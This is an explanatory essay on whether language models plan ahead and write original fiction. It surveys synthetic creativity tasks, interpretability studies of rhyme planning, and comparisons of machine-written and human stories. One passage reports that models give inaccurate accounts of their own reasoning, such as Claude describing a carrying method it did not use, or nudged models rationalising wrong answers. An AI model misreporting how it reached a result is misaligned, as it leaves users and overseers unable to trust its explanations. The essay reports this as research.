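The easiest way to do this is to choose a parent and then pick two of its children. A model that worked this way would need to learn only 5 × 500 = 2,500 parent-child links. But next-token training teaches the model to predict the parent from the two children already in its context, which is another Clever Hans cheat. Training then doesn't push the model to choose the parent in advance, so it has to learn which child can follow which, and there are about 5 × 500 × 500 = 1.25 million such pairs. The largest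 model in the study trained on 50,000 examples, enough to show each link about 40 times but only about 4% of the pairs.

In *triangle discovery*, the model must find three points that are all linked to each other in a network of 999 points, which it must again learn from examples. The researchers compare this to a line they attribute to Benjamin Franklin, "Your argument is sound, nothing but sound." The two meanings of *sound* share a word, and each must also make sense as a description of an argument.

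The other two tasks, *circle construction* and *line construction*, require new patterns but no stored facts. The model writes a scrambled list of links that can be rearranged into a ring or a line. For example, C–D, A–B, D–A, B–C can be rearranged into the ring A–B–C–D–A. The scrambling has to be new, so R–S, P–Q, S–P, Q–R counts as a repeat because it is the same list with different letters. The researchers think of the letters as characters and the rearrangement as the resolution of a conflict, so changing the characters' names doesn't make a new plot.

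The first two tasks are meant to capture Boden's combinational creativity, and the other two her exploratory creativity. Of these four tasks, only sibling discovery becomes easy if the answer is written in the right order. Writing the answer backwards solves the path-star task, but a ring has no natural starting point because all its links are equivalent.

### The creativity score

The researchers score a model by the share of its outputs that are valid, new and different from each other:

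score = number of distinct outputs that are coherent and not in the training set ÷ number of all outputs

Suppose a model produces 100 strings. Sixty are coherent, meaning they obey the rules of the task. Twenty of those were in the training set, which leaves 40. Ten of the 40 are duplicates of others, which leaves 30, so the score is 30/100 = 0.30. A model therefore can't score well by producing nonsense, copying the training set or repeating one good string.

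A model's outputs can be varied without being original. In one sibling-discovery experiment, the variety of a next-token model's valid outputs rose throughout training, but its creativity score peaked and then fell as it repeated more of its training examples. In almost all the experiments, copying was the main reason for low scores.

### Learning the whole string at once

On the largest model tested, Google's Gemma with 2 billion weights, adding teacherless training to ordinary training raised the score on all four tasks. On the two discovery tasks the improvement was nearly fivefold. The researchers had chosen a training setting that favoured next-token prediction, so the comparison was fair to it. The improved model still wrote one token at a time, so the experiment is evidence against training only on next-token prediction, not against writing one token at a time. Teacherless training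 helped a GPT-2 model of 86 million weights much less or not at all.

The researchers also tested a text diffusion model, which doesn't write from left to right. It is trained to fill in hidden tokens in a text. It writes by starting with only blanks and filling them in over many steps, 128 in this case, so it can choose the punchline before the set-up. A diffusion model with 90 million weights scored up to five times as high as the 86-million-weight GPT-2, and the pattern was similar at around 400 million weights. The paper says that diffusion was consistently better, but in their conference slides Wu, Raghunathan and colleagues make an exception of sibling discovery, which they say "appears too easy".

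*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why discrete diffusion models produce new strings. It attributes the novelty to the design of the diffusion process and the network rather than to a failure to learn the data. The theory doesn't yet cover the kind of network that large language models use.

### Random letters at the start

Temperature introduces chance at the end of the calculation, when the model already has its probabilities. Nagarajan and colleagues tried introducing it at the beginning. Their method, seed-conditioning, puts an unrelated random string (the seed), typically ten capital letters, before each training example. After training, they gave the model new seeds and always took its most likely next token. This would produce the same output every time without seeds, but the seeded outputs were varied and scored about as well as those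 from temperature sampling, and in some settings better. Gemma scored almost nothing without seeds, even with temperature sampling, because its outputs had collapsed.

The researchers don't know why this works. They suggest that a model without a seed has to account for many possible ideas when it calculates the probabilities for its first word, while a seed lets it commit to one, such as *sneakers*, before deciding how to begin the joke. For the small GPT-2 on the discovery tasks, the advantage of seeds over temperature depended on a setting that excluded unlikely tokens. Seeds did not help the diffusion model. The benefit is also uncertain outside these tasks, since seeds made no difference when the researchers had models summarize news articles.

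Others have tried random strings on models that had no such training. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) and *Gacha Decoding* (2026) both include prompts that give an assistant a random string to guide its choices. *Moir* (2026) had an assistant model with 7 billion weights generate text without a prompt. More than 52% of the outputs began with the same token, a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Putting one random token in front cut the share of the most common first token to 0.66%. A little randomness can therefore reverse a severe loss of variety, at least in the opening words, but it doesn't make the writing any better.

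In *Multiple Token Divergence* (2025), Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues raised scores on all four of Nagarajan's tasks by changing how trained models picked their tokens. Their models have a small extra module that quickly guesses what the full network will predict. Scores rose on the discovery tasks when the researchers pushed the choice of tokens towards this module's guesses, and on the construction tasks when they pushed it away from them.

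They then tried the method on short stories by a model with 7 billion weights. A slight push away from the easy guesses gave the best result on ten criteria, including overall impression and nuanced characters. The unaltered model came first on six, including coherence and sentences that flow naturally. The strongest push towards the easy guesses produced the least purple prose. Another language model judged the stories, and we can infer little from the rankings about how much better the stories were. Still, the experiment suggests that the best way of choosing words depends on what a passage needs.

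### Needing more examples

Nagarajan and colleagues call their finding a "data-inefficiency result", meaning that a model trained on next-token prediction does learn their tasks but needs more examples. They expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows. They describe the path-star failure, by contrast, as an impossibility result, in which learning breaks down unless the model has exponentially more data or computation.

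That could still matter for fiction. A model can train on billions of ordinary sentences, but on far fewer novels with a well-planned twist. A method that needs hundreds of times as many examples might learn grammar perfectly and still have too few plots to learn from. This is speculation, because the evidence from real text is thin. In the summarization experiments, teacherless training made larger GPT-2 models' summaries slightly more varied at the same quality on one collection of articles, but the effect was not always noticeable on another.

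The experiments also left out much of what current systems do, since none of the models was trained with reinforcement learning or wrote down its reasoning before answering. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), which uses star-shaped maps to study planning in large language models, trains them without written steps because a model that can write down its reasoning no longer has to plan silently. In a talk also called *Roll the dice and look before you leap*, Nagarajan replies that if reinforcement learning only brings out skills the base model already has, it is still worth teaching the base model efficiently. He also asks how anyone would use reinforcement learning to improve originality.

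Nagarajan and colleagues argue that failure on a minimal task guarantees failure on more complex ones. That claim is too strong for large models. A small network trained from scratch on meaningless symbols has no other training to draw on, while a large one may already have learned to work backwards from other material in its training. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* itself allows that suitable earlier training could make the path-star task learnable. Researchers have since found that a large model can choose a rhyme before it writes the line leading up to it.

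### From symbols to stories

Bachmann and Nagarajan illustrate their worry about fiction with a story of two friends, Alex and Bob, fighting an evil king. Bob suddenly attacks Alex and loses. As he dies, he reveals that he was a double agent, that the king had ordered the attack and that he lost on purpose. He passes on the king's secrets, and Alex uses them to win.

A person writing this story has to know Bob's secret before writing the attack, because the attack has to fail in a way that the secret will later explain. When a model in training reaches the confession, it already has the failed attack in its context and can predict much of the confession from it. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, without testing it, that the model would therefore never learn to plan the secret, and would instead write arbitrary twists and contrive explanations for them afterwards.

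As in the tasks with symbols, an author of fiction needs to choose a twist before laying its clues. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) likewise compares the star-shaped map to writing a story with its resolution in mind. But the conjecture concerns a model that learns only from the raw text of stories, while real training data also includes reviews, plot summaries and study guides. Many of these identify the traitor before discussing the clues, so they could teach a model about planning much as the subgoals did on the star-shaped map.

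The score carries over to literature much less well. In sibling discovery, "boots, slippers, footwear" would earn as much as "spies, shoes, sneakers", although only the second is a joke. Circle construction gives no credit for repeating a pattern with new names. By that standard, *West Side Story* would be a repeat of *Romeo and Juliet* and would earn nothing for its songs or its New York setting. The tasks also have no reader. They count a string of symbols as original because it wasn't in the training set, whereas the ending of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* is surprising because readers have trusted the narrator for a whole book.

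## Planning by human writers and inside language models

In their story of the double agent, Bachmann and Nagarajan assume that a human author knows the secret before writing the attack. Researchers have recorded people as they write to test whether they plan ahead. More recently, others have examined a language model's internal activity as it generates text to test whether it plans too.

### How people plan what they write

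*A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing* (1981), by the rhetoric specialist Linda Flower and the psychologist John Hayes, is based on observations of writers at work. Flower and Hayes asked people to say everything that went through their minds as they wrote, including false starts and half-formed thoughts, but not to analyse themselves. One assignment was to describe their job for the teenage readers of *Seventeen* magazine. Flower and Hayes then studied the transcripts alongside the notes and drafts.

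Flower and Hayes found that planning, drafting and revising could interrupt one another at any point, though writing teachers of the time often taught them as successive stages. A writer in the middle of a sentence might reread the previous one, dislike it, and realize that the whole piece needed a different purpose. Flower and Hayes's model therefore treats planning, putting ideas into words, and reviewing as processes that a writer can start at any moment, with a "monitor" that determines when to switch. Writers set large and small goals, and sometimes replaced a large goal because of something they discovered while writing.

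The recordings revealed little about how people form sentences, because writers are mostly unaware of doing it. Hayes also revised the writing model in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, removing the monitor and no longer treating planning and reviewing as separate processes.

Writers' accounts of planning vary widely. In "The Philosophy of Composition" (1846), Edgar Allan Poe claims that he composed "The Raven" from its ending, "with the precision and rigid consequence of a mathematical problem". He says he first settled on a length of about a hundred lines, a melancholy tone and a one-word refrain, and chose "Nevermore" for its sound. He then needed a creature that could repeat the word without understanding it, and chose a raven over a parrot. He wrote the climactic stanza first so that he could keep the stanzas before it weaker.

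E. L. Doctorow described almost the opposite method to The Paris Review (1986). He began his novel *Ragtime* by writing about the wall he was facing, because he was desperate to write something. That led him to the house, which was built in 1906, and then to the trolley cars and white summer clothes of that time. When he started a book, he didn't know how it would end. He compared writing to driving at night, when "you never see further than your headlights" but can still complete the trip.

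Doctorow also said that he had probably never finished anything in under six or eight drafts. He didn't always notice at once when he had left the road. Trouble on page 100 might mean he had gone wrong on page 50 and had to trace his way back. LeCun's formula for accumulating errors leaves out this kind of repair.

These accounts may be unreliable. Poe published his essay more than a year after the poem had made him famous, and many critics suspect that he tidied up the story or invented much of it. Doctorow gave his account while entertaining an audience of about five hundred. Even sincere people can be wrong about why they chose something. In an experiment reported by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason.

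Writers' sayings also change as other writers repeat them. Lauren Beukes, in *It's Like Taking a Road Trip at Night*, paraphrases Doctorow as saying that you know where you are going and some of the landmarks on the way, but Doctorow had said that he didn't know the destination. Her version still plausibly describes how a novelist might work.

Thinking aloud is better evidence than an interview because it doesn't depend on memory, though the writers in those experiments were working on short assignments. The evidence as a whole suggests that human writers plan by setting goals of different sizes, choosing some words with a later point in mind, and changing the goals when the draft turns out differently. Much of the apparent foresight in a finished book comes from revision. A novelist who discovers who the murderer is while writing chapter twenty can go back and add the clues to chapter two,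 and readers will think she knew from the start.

Novelists don't always know the ending when they begin. A fair test of a language model would check whether it can choose words now because of something it will write later, and whether it can go back and revise what it has written.

### The rabbit at the end of the line

The best-known evidence that a model can do the first of these comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

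A model could improvise this line, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. It could also choose "rabbit" first and write the line to end with it. Anthropic had guessed that Claude was improvising.

To find out, the researchers trained a second network to translate the model's internal activity into 30 million "features". A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a word, a topic or a rhyming sound. They then worked backwards from "rabbit" to find the features that led the model to choose it.

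Some of the important features were active at the line break, which is itself a token. Before the model had written any of the second line, the sound of "grab it" had activated features for words that rhyme with it, including "rabbit" and "habit".

This alone doesn't prove that the model used them, so the researchers changed the features to see whether the output would change. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "a powerful habit" instead. In another test, they suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" from a different poem. They tried this at different tokens, one at a time, and it affected the final word only when they did it at the line break.

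The planned word also shaped the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped the model choose "like" in "like a starving rabbit". Without the "rabbit" features, the model did not write the comparison.

The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After the first line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". With "rabbit", it wrote about lighting "the path of a lone white rabbit". In both cases it wrote a new line to suit the injected word, even though that word didn't rhyme with "light".

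The 70% measures how often the model followed a plan that the researchers imposed, not how often it plans on its own. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either their tools missed some plans or the model sometimes improvises. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are cases where it succeeded.

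Planning a last word doesn't guarantee a good line. When researchers injected "green" as the planned last word in a poem about a bot named Claude, the model continued with "who tried to be helpful and green".

### How prediction can teach preparation

It may seem strange that a model with this training would prepare for a word half a line away, since the loss grades each token separately. But the computations behind the tokens are connected. At every position the network stores its intermediate results, and later positions can read them. If ℓⱼ is the loss on token j, then ℓⱼ depends on the computation at every position i up to j. Training therefore adjusts the computation at position i according to

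effect on ℓᵢ + effect on ℓᵢ₊₁ + … + effect on ℓ_T

Only the first term concerns the next token. The others reward the network for computing something at the line break that helps it predict the rhyme seven or eight tokens later, even if this doesn't help it predict the first word of the line.

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call this "pre-caching". They contrast it with "breadcrumbs", where the model computes only what it needs for the next token and the results happen to be useful later. Information about later words can appear inside a model in either case, but only pre-caching involves computing something specifically for those words.

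To tell them apart, they trained "myopic" models by removing the later terms from the sum. A myopic model can still use its earlier computations, but it was not trained to make them useful for later tokens. On an artificial arithmetic task that required preparation, ordinary models had errors below 0.1, while myopic models had errors of about 1 or more, little better than always answering zero.

On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights had an average loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could see only the latest token had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model got about 94% of the benefit of seeing the earlier text without learning to prepare for later text. However, the training passages were at most 64 tokens long, so planning had little chance to help. In further tests on models with up to 2.8 billion weights,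 pre-caching was more important in larger models.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs explanation. In Google's Gemma 2, the features that helped most in predicting words several tokens ahead tended to be those directly useful for predicting the next token, rather than those the model had computed for later.

Next-token prediction can encourage planning in another way, because the people who wrote the training text had plans. If a poet chose "rabbit" first and then wrote "like a starving" to lead up to it, a model that has already guessed "rabbit" can predict "like" more easily. Guessing the planned rhyme early lowers the loss on the words before it as well as on the rhyme itself.

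Grammar can also create an incentive to plan ahead. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) asked models to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", a model must already represent the word "accountant".

But teacher forcing weakens the incentive to plan, as Hanna and Ameisen point out, citing Bachmann and Nagarajan. If a model in training fails to predict "an", it receives "an" anyway and can then predict "accountant" without having planned. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output may face more pressure to plan, because it has to continue from its own bad choices.

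### Does planning grow with size?

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to choose earlier words that lead up to the later word, which they call backward planning.

The researchers tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. The two smallest always chose "a" over "an". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct. The 4- and 8-billion-weight models chose "an" much more often when the researchers strengthened the features for the planned word, so these models seem to have had the beginnings of the same mechanism.

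The results for couplets were less impressive. The 14-billion-weight model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but it wrote most of the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, it used the end of the first line to find the sound it had to match. When Hanna and Ameisen steered it towards a different rhyme, the words before the rhyme changed too, but they didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach. A few couplets showed signs of planning for a short phrase such as "in the night".

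In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They measured how a model's activity differs between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added that difference to the model's activity at the end of a couplet's first line. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

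They also took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the last word, and asked the models for a new last word. The models gave a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have made that rhyme more likely. Planning was stronger in larger models and in instruction-tuned models.

These results are easier to reconcile if most of the preparation happens late in the line. Maar and colleagues analysed four couplets in the 9-billion-weight Gemma and found that two small components, which copy information from earlier tokens, produced most of the steering effect. These components usually mattered only towards the end of the line. Writing "bathed in a golden" to set up "light" is planning, but only a few words ahead.

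Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the place where models keep the rhyme. They gave a model two versions of a first line, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". They then copied the internal activity at a single token from the second version into the first, and counted how often the model's next line rhymed with "fear". Here are their results for four of the models, averaged over five such pairs:

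| Model | Weights | New rhyme after copying at the last word | New rhyme after copying at the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Copying the activity at "fear" mostly shows that the model looks up the word it has to rhyme with, which an improviser would do too. The line break is a better place to test for a plan like the one in Claude, and only the 27-billion-weight Gemma passed that test. Yet a simple statistical method could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family. The Qwen and Llama models apparently stored this information without using it. Llama's failure also shows that size alone doesn't produce this kind of plan.

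Smaller models can rhyme without planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tested a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights on the carrot couplet. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features for "habit" had no effect until the last word, so the model was improvising. Its line is arguably funnier than Claude's, and readers could not tell from the two lines which one was planned.

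The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. In one program that sorted a list, it wrote a comma because it planned to write a "1" several tokens later. Nainani and colleagues found that it switched between planning and improvising even within a single task.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the Claude result in four models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion weights. When he injected a word at the line break, it nearly always became the first word of the next line and left the rhyme unchanged. His tools were much less detailed than Anthropic's and might have missed a plan, so he also ran a test that didn't depend on them, replacing all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. This produced the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing. Jacopin thinks his findings limit where the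 Claude result applies but don't refute it.

Rhyme is also an unusually favourable case for planning, because the form sets in advance where the important word will fall. In ordinary web text, Ma and Rui's method could predict a model's words a few tokens ahead, but at eight tokens it did no better than guessing from word frequencies. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that how far ahead a model prepares depends on the task. Small models prepared only a few tokens ahead in text with grammar-like rules, but further ahead when they had to find a path.

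Some researchers claim to have found plans for whole responses. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) reports that a model's activity when it reads a prompt can predict the length of its response and the choice of characters in a story. Hanna and Ameisen object that being able to predict an output doesn't show that the model planned it. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, anyone can predict its later numbers, but it doesn't need to plan them.

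### Plans that the model writes down

The plans described so far exist only in the network's internal activity. Maar and colleagues call these implicit plans, as opposed to explicit plans, which the model writes in its output. Many current systems are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. For a detective story, that working can include the private notes that name the murderer in advance.

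A written plan requires much less foresight from the network, and it can be as long as the context allows. The model can also reread the plan, find a clue that gives too much away and write a new version. This kind of revision is closer to what Flower and Hayes's writers did than anything in the rhyme experiments. Developers have built systems for long fiction around such outlines.

A model's account of its own thinking isn't always accurate, though. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Inside the network, one set of features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Maar and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models wrote reasoning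 that justified it. Poe's explanation of how he wrote "The Raven" may similarly have been a justification he came up with afterwards.

A model's written plan for a story is useful if it changes the story, even if it doesn't describe the network's inner workings. Researchers could test whether a plan changes the story by replacing the murderer's name in the plan for a mystery and checking whether the clues change to fit. They could also delete the plan halfway through the story and check which parts of it the model still carries out.

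### From a couplet to a plot

Claude's plan for the carrot couplet concerned one word, about half a dozen tokens ahead. The plot of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* depends on a secret that affects nearly every scene of the novel. None of these studies found a hidden plan on anything like that scale, and most didn't look for one. A longer plan is possible in principle, because the network can still use what it stored at earlier tokens when it processes later ones, as long as the earlier tokens remain in its context.

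The models in these studies are also old or small. Claude 3.5 Haiku is more than two years old, and the largest open model among them has 70 billion weights. Hidden planning may be more common in today's leading models, especially since they have had much more reinforcement learning, but these experiments don't show whether it is.

A written outline could help a writer keep track of the secret in *Ackroyd* from the first chapter to the last, much as written reasoning helps models keep track of a long proof, but it wouldn't supply the sentences. When the butler goes to telephone the police, Christie's narrator is left with the body and says only "I did what little had to be done." On a first reading this sounds like a doctor doing his duty, but a rereader knows he was removing evidence of his own crime. To write that sentence, an author has to keep both meanings in mind while choosing a few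 plain words, or try many versions and recognize the one that works.

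## How model-written fiction differs from human fiction

Researchers can also compare models' stories with people's without looking inside the models. Most of these comparisons find that models' stories resemble one another more than people's do and have neater plots. Judging which of these differences are faults is harder.

### Sixty models and sixty people

In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas asked 60 people and 60 models to write creative stories of at most five sentences, each containing three given words, such as *stamp*, *letter* and *send*. The instructions ruled out the obvious plot, which for these words was someone stamping a letter and sending it. The people were members of the British public rather than professional writers, and the models were roughly of GPT-4's generation. Each person and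 model received four sets of words, and the researchers kept 431 stories after discarding those that were too short or too long.

To measure variety, they used software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, which makes it possible to calculate how similar two texts are. A story's score was its average distance from the other stories that used the same three words:

variety of a story = average of (1 − its similarity to each of the other stories)

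The people's stories scored consistently higher and shared less wording with one another. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories and "the heart of a bustling" 13 times, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the people's stories. Each model wrote only one story per set of words, so the overlap was not one program repeating itself. However, the researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, which removes some of the rarer word choices.

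The models also scored lower on novelty and surprise, but the formulas for these are a long way from what a reader would mean by the words. For novelty, the researchers calculated D, the average difference in meaning between a story's main words, and compared it with the same figure for the whole collection:

novelty = 2 × |D(story) − D(all stories)|

The formula ignores the sign of the difference, so a story whose words are unusually closely related scores as high on novelty as one whose words are unusually far apart. Surprise is the average change in D from one sentence to the next. This measure could give a non sequitur a high score, and it would not capture the surprise of the sentence in which Christie's narrator hides his crime, which depends on what the reader learns later.

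Models repeat plots as well as phrases. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) summarises a study by Xu and colleagues (2025), who found that plot elements from one model-written story kept recurring when models wrote again. Plots by human writers hardly ever recurred.

By contrast, Wilkens found that machine-written fiction was less homogeneous than human fiction, and that vocabulary only weakly distinguished the two. He generated chapters using invented author biographies and compared them with prestigious human novels. The 60 models in the earlier study all received the same short instructions, whereas different biographies give a model different starting points. The variety of a model's fiction may therefore depend a good deal on the variety of its prompts.

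### Tidy plots

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of plots. It uses 10,272 human short stories from published anthologies. A model worked out a premise for each, and five other models wrote stories from the same premises: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. These models were recent in spring 2026, but most have since been superseded. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words.

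A language model then answered 304 questions about every story, such as how often it jumps in time. When people checked a sample of 240 answers, they mostly agreed with them. Here are some of the largest differences:

| Feature of the story | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices bring about the resolution | 46% | 69% |
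| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| Bodily sensations and metaphors convey emotion | 38% | 81% |
| The text names emotions outright | 29% | 8% |
| The text refers to specific books or authors | 47% | 24% |
| The narrator addresses the reader directly | 28% | 7% |

In the researchers' example, a human mystery might open at the funeral and move back through decades, while a model would go from the first clue to the reveal. Human stories also scored higher on how much a revelation makes readers reinterpret earlier scenes. Nagarajan's artificial tasks were meant to capture this kind of planned surprise.

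The researchers trained a classifier to tell human stories from machine-written ones using only the answers about narrative, not style. It scored 93.2 out of 100 on a measure that weights both kinds of story equally. They then had Gemini rewrite the clichés and purple prose in 278 of its own stories. The score on that set fell only from 95.5 to 93.9, so better sentences did little to make the stories harder to identify.

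Each model had its own habits. GPT-5.4 used gossip to move the plot in 64% of its stories, and Gemini gave 88% of its stories a bleak, oppressive setting. But the models resembled one another. When the researchers represented each story's answers as a point in space, any two models' averages were closer to each other than the human average was to any model's. Russell and colleagues cite several earlier studies of this sameness, including *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025).

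They also report that the human story was the rarest of the six versions for 57.8% of the premises, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance. They defined a story's rarity as its average distance from its 25 nearest neighbours. This measure probably exaggerates the difference, because five-sixths of the collection is machine-written, so a machine's story has more potential neighbours of its own kind. By another of their measures, which avoids this problem, human stories lay 22% further from the human average than a typical model's stories lay from that model's average.

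The premises may also have favoured the human stories. A short premise leaves out most of the flashbacks and subplots of the story it came from, so the models had to add their own without being prompted to. To measure this effect, researchers would have to give the same premises to new human writers.

### Characters with finished stories

*CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examines the protagonists of 200 stories that amateurs posted on Reddit and 4,400 stories by eight models: GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama, Phi-3 and Mistral. All eight are small or old by current standards. Another copy of Llama classified each protagonist on eight scales from literary theory, such as complex or simple, and changing or static. The task is not easy even for people, and the experts who labelled the test stories agreed only moderately.

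The typical human-written protagonist and the typical machine-written one scored the same on most of the scales. Both were coherent, complex and easy to understand. The clearest difference was that most of the human stories ended with something about the protagonist unresolved, while most of the models' stories settled everything. The models' protagonists were also more likely to change during the story and to stand for an idea. Larger models produced much the same kinds of character as smaller ones.

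Brei and colleagues conclude that models "play it safe", though not always. When the researchers used each prompt several times, only 3% of the prompts produced the same kind of ending every time. An open ending also isn't always a sign of art, since an amateur's story that simply stops would count as open. *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, by contrast, resolves its narrator's story about as completely as possible, ending with his full confession and his plan to kill himself.

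### Different or worse?

The same difficulty arises with poetry. Walsh and colleagues (2024), whose GPT-4-era study Wilkens also summarises, compared 5,760 poems by GPT models with 3,874 by people. The models could write correctly in various forms, but they used a narrow vocabulary and strongly favoured rhyme, four-line stanzas, iambic metre (alternating unstressed and stressed syllables) and the word "we".

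Donne's "A Valediction: Forbidding Mourning" fits this description, apart from the narrow vocabulary. It has nine rhymed four-line stanzas in iambic metre, and its narrator speaks for a couple ("So let us melt, and make no noise"). These choices are fine in a single poem, but they become a weakness when a writer makes them by default, whatever the subject.

It isn't always a mistake for a narrator to explain the theme. *Middlemarch* ends with its narrator telling readers that the good of the world partly depends on "unhistoric acts", and few people wish George Eliot had left that out. A classifier can identify a model's stories by their explicit themes and tidy plots, but that doesn't show the stories are bad, since it could probably identify Hemingway's by their short sentences. The human average in these studies comes from online volunteers, Reddit users or authors in anthologies, depending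 on the study. It isn't a standard of excellence, because a great book would be unusual in any of those groups.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, tried to measure quality more directly by having language models score 50 canonical stories, 30 pulp stories and 20 machine-written ones for cultural, emotional and philosophical depth. The canonical stories scored highest on all three and the machine-written ones lowest. The gaps were more than 2.4 standard deviations for cultural and philosophical depth, but only 1.68 for emotional depth. Wang and Zhou suggest that models can learn patterns of emotion from their training data more easily than a critical stance.

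The judges scored each story twice, once from its text and once from its title and reputation, and the scores were nearly identical. Wang and Zhou count this in favour of their method. But the judges could also have recognised stories such as Kafka's *The Metamorphosis* from the text and scored them by their reputation. Excellent stories that nobody has written about would make a better test.

### Ghosts, quiet and humming

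The essayist Sam Kriss catalogued the style of machine-written prose in *The New York Times Magazine* in December 2025. Read Max's *Will A.I. writing ever be good?* quotes him at length on its fiction. He finds shadows, memories, whispers and above all ghosts in these stories. The models also describe things as quiet or softly humming, often when this doesn't fit the scene. When Kriss asked ChatGPT for a story about a party, it described "the soft hum of distant conversation". Its essay about pebbles used the word "quiet" ten times in 759 words.

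Model-written fiction also repeats character names. According to excerpts in *Sam Kriss on AI Writing* (2025), the heroine of a machine-written science fiction story is very often called Elara Voss, and the hero Kael. Hundreds of self-published books on Amazon now feature an Elara or Elena Voss, and none did before 2023.

The blogger Nostalgebraist identified a habit in the fiction of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025. He called it the "eyeball kick", a term he borrowed from the poet Allen Ginsberg. Astral Codex Ten explains this as a flashy stylistic move that immediately catches the reader's attention. One of its examples from R1 begins "When the jar of Sam's laughter shattered". Many eyeball kicks, like this one, join something abstract or bodiless to something a person could touch, taste or see.

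Good poets use the recipe too. In "The Garden", Andrew Marvell writes of "a green thought in a green shade". Thoughts have no colour, but by this point the man in the poem has left company and ambition for a garden, and his mind is taking on the colour of the leaves around him. The image depends on the stanzas before it, whereas R1's jar of laughter could appear in almost any sad story about a summer.

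Astral Codex Ten describes bad taste as the overuse of tricks that are easy to perform and impressive at first. On this view, there is little wrong with a single eyeball kick, but one every few sentences is too many. People can learn such habits too. The essay quotes a Kenyan writer whose prose readers mistake for ChatGPT's. He traces his style to a school exam that rewarded proverbs and impressive vocabulary. Kriss instead attributes the models' odd imagery to their never having seen or tasted anything.

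### The story about AI and grief

The story that Sam Altman posted in March 2025 contains most of these habits, and many readers admired it anyway. *They Took MY Job?* reprints it with his whole prompt: "Please write a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief." (Metafiction is fiction that draws attention to its own artifice.) The narrator is a language model. A woman called Mila asks it to speak as Kai, whom she has lost, and it answers her using his old messages until her visits dwindle and stop. It also admits that it invented Mila and Kai because the prompt required characters.

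Kriss found "quiet", "hum", "humming", "liminal", "ghosts" and two uses of "echo" in about 1,100 words. The story also has eyeball kicks, such as Kai dying on a Thursday, "that liminal day that tastes of almost-Friday". The reader learns nothing about Thursday, Kai or Mila from that phrase.

One of the better lines comes when the developers remove some of the model's connections in an update, and it remarks, "They don't tell you what they take." The sentence is plain, has no imagery, and fits both the machine and a person losing their memory. The writer Patrick McKenzie thought that giants of the genre would wish they had written it, and said this was the first genuinely moving meditation on grief he had read by anything other than a human.

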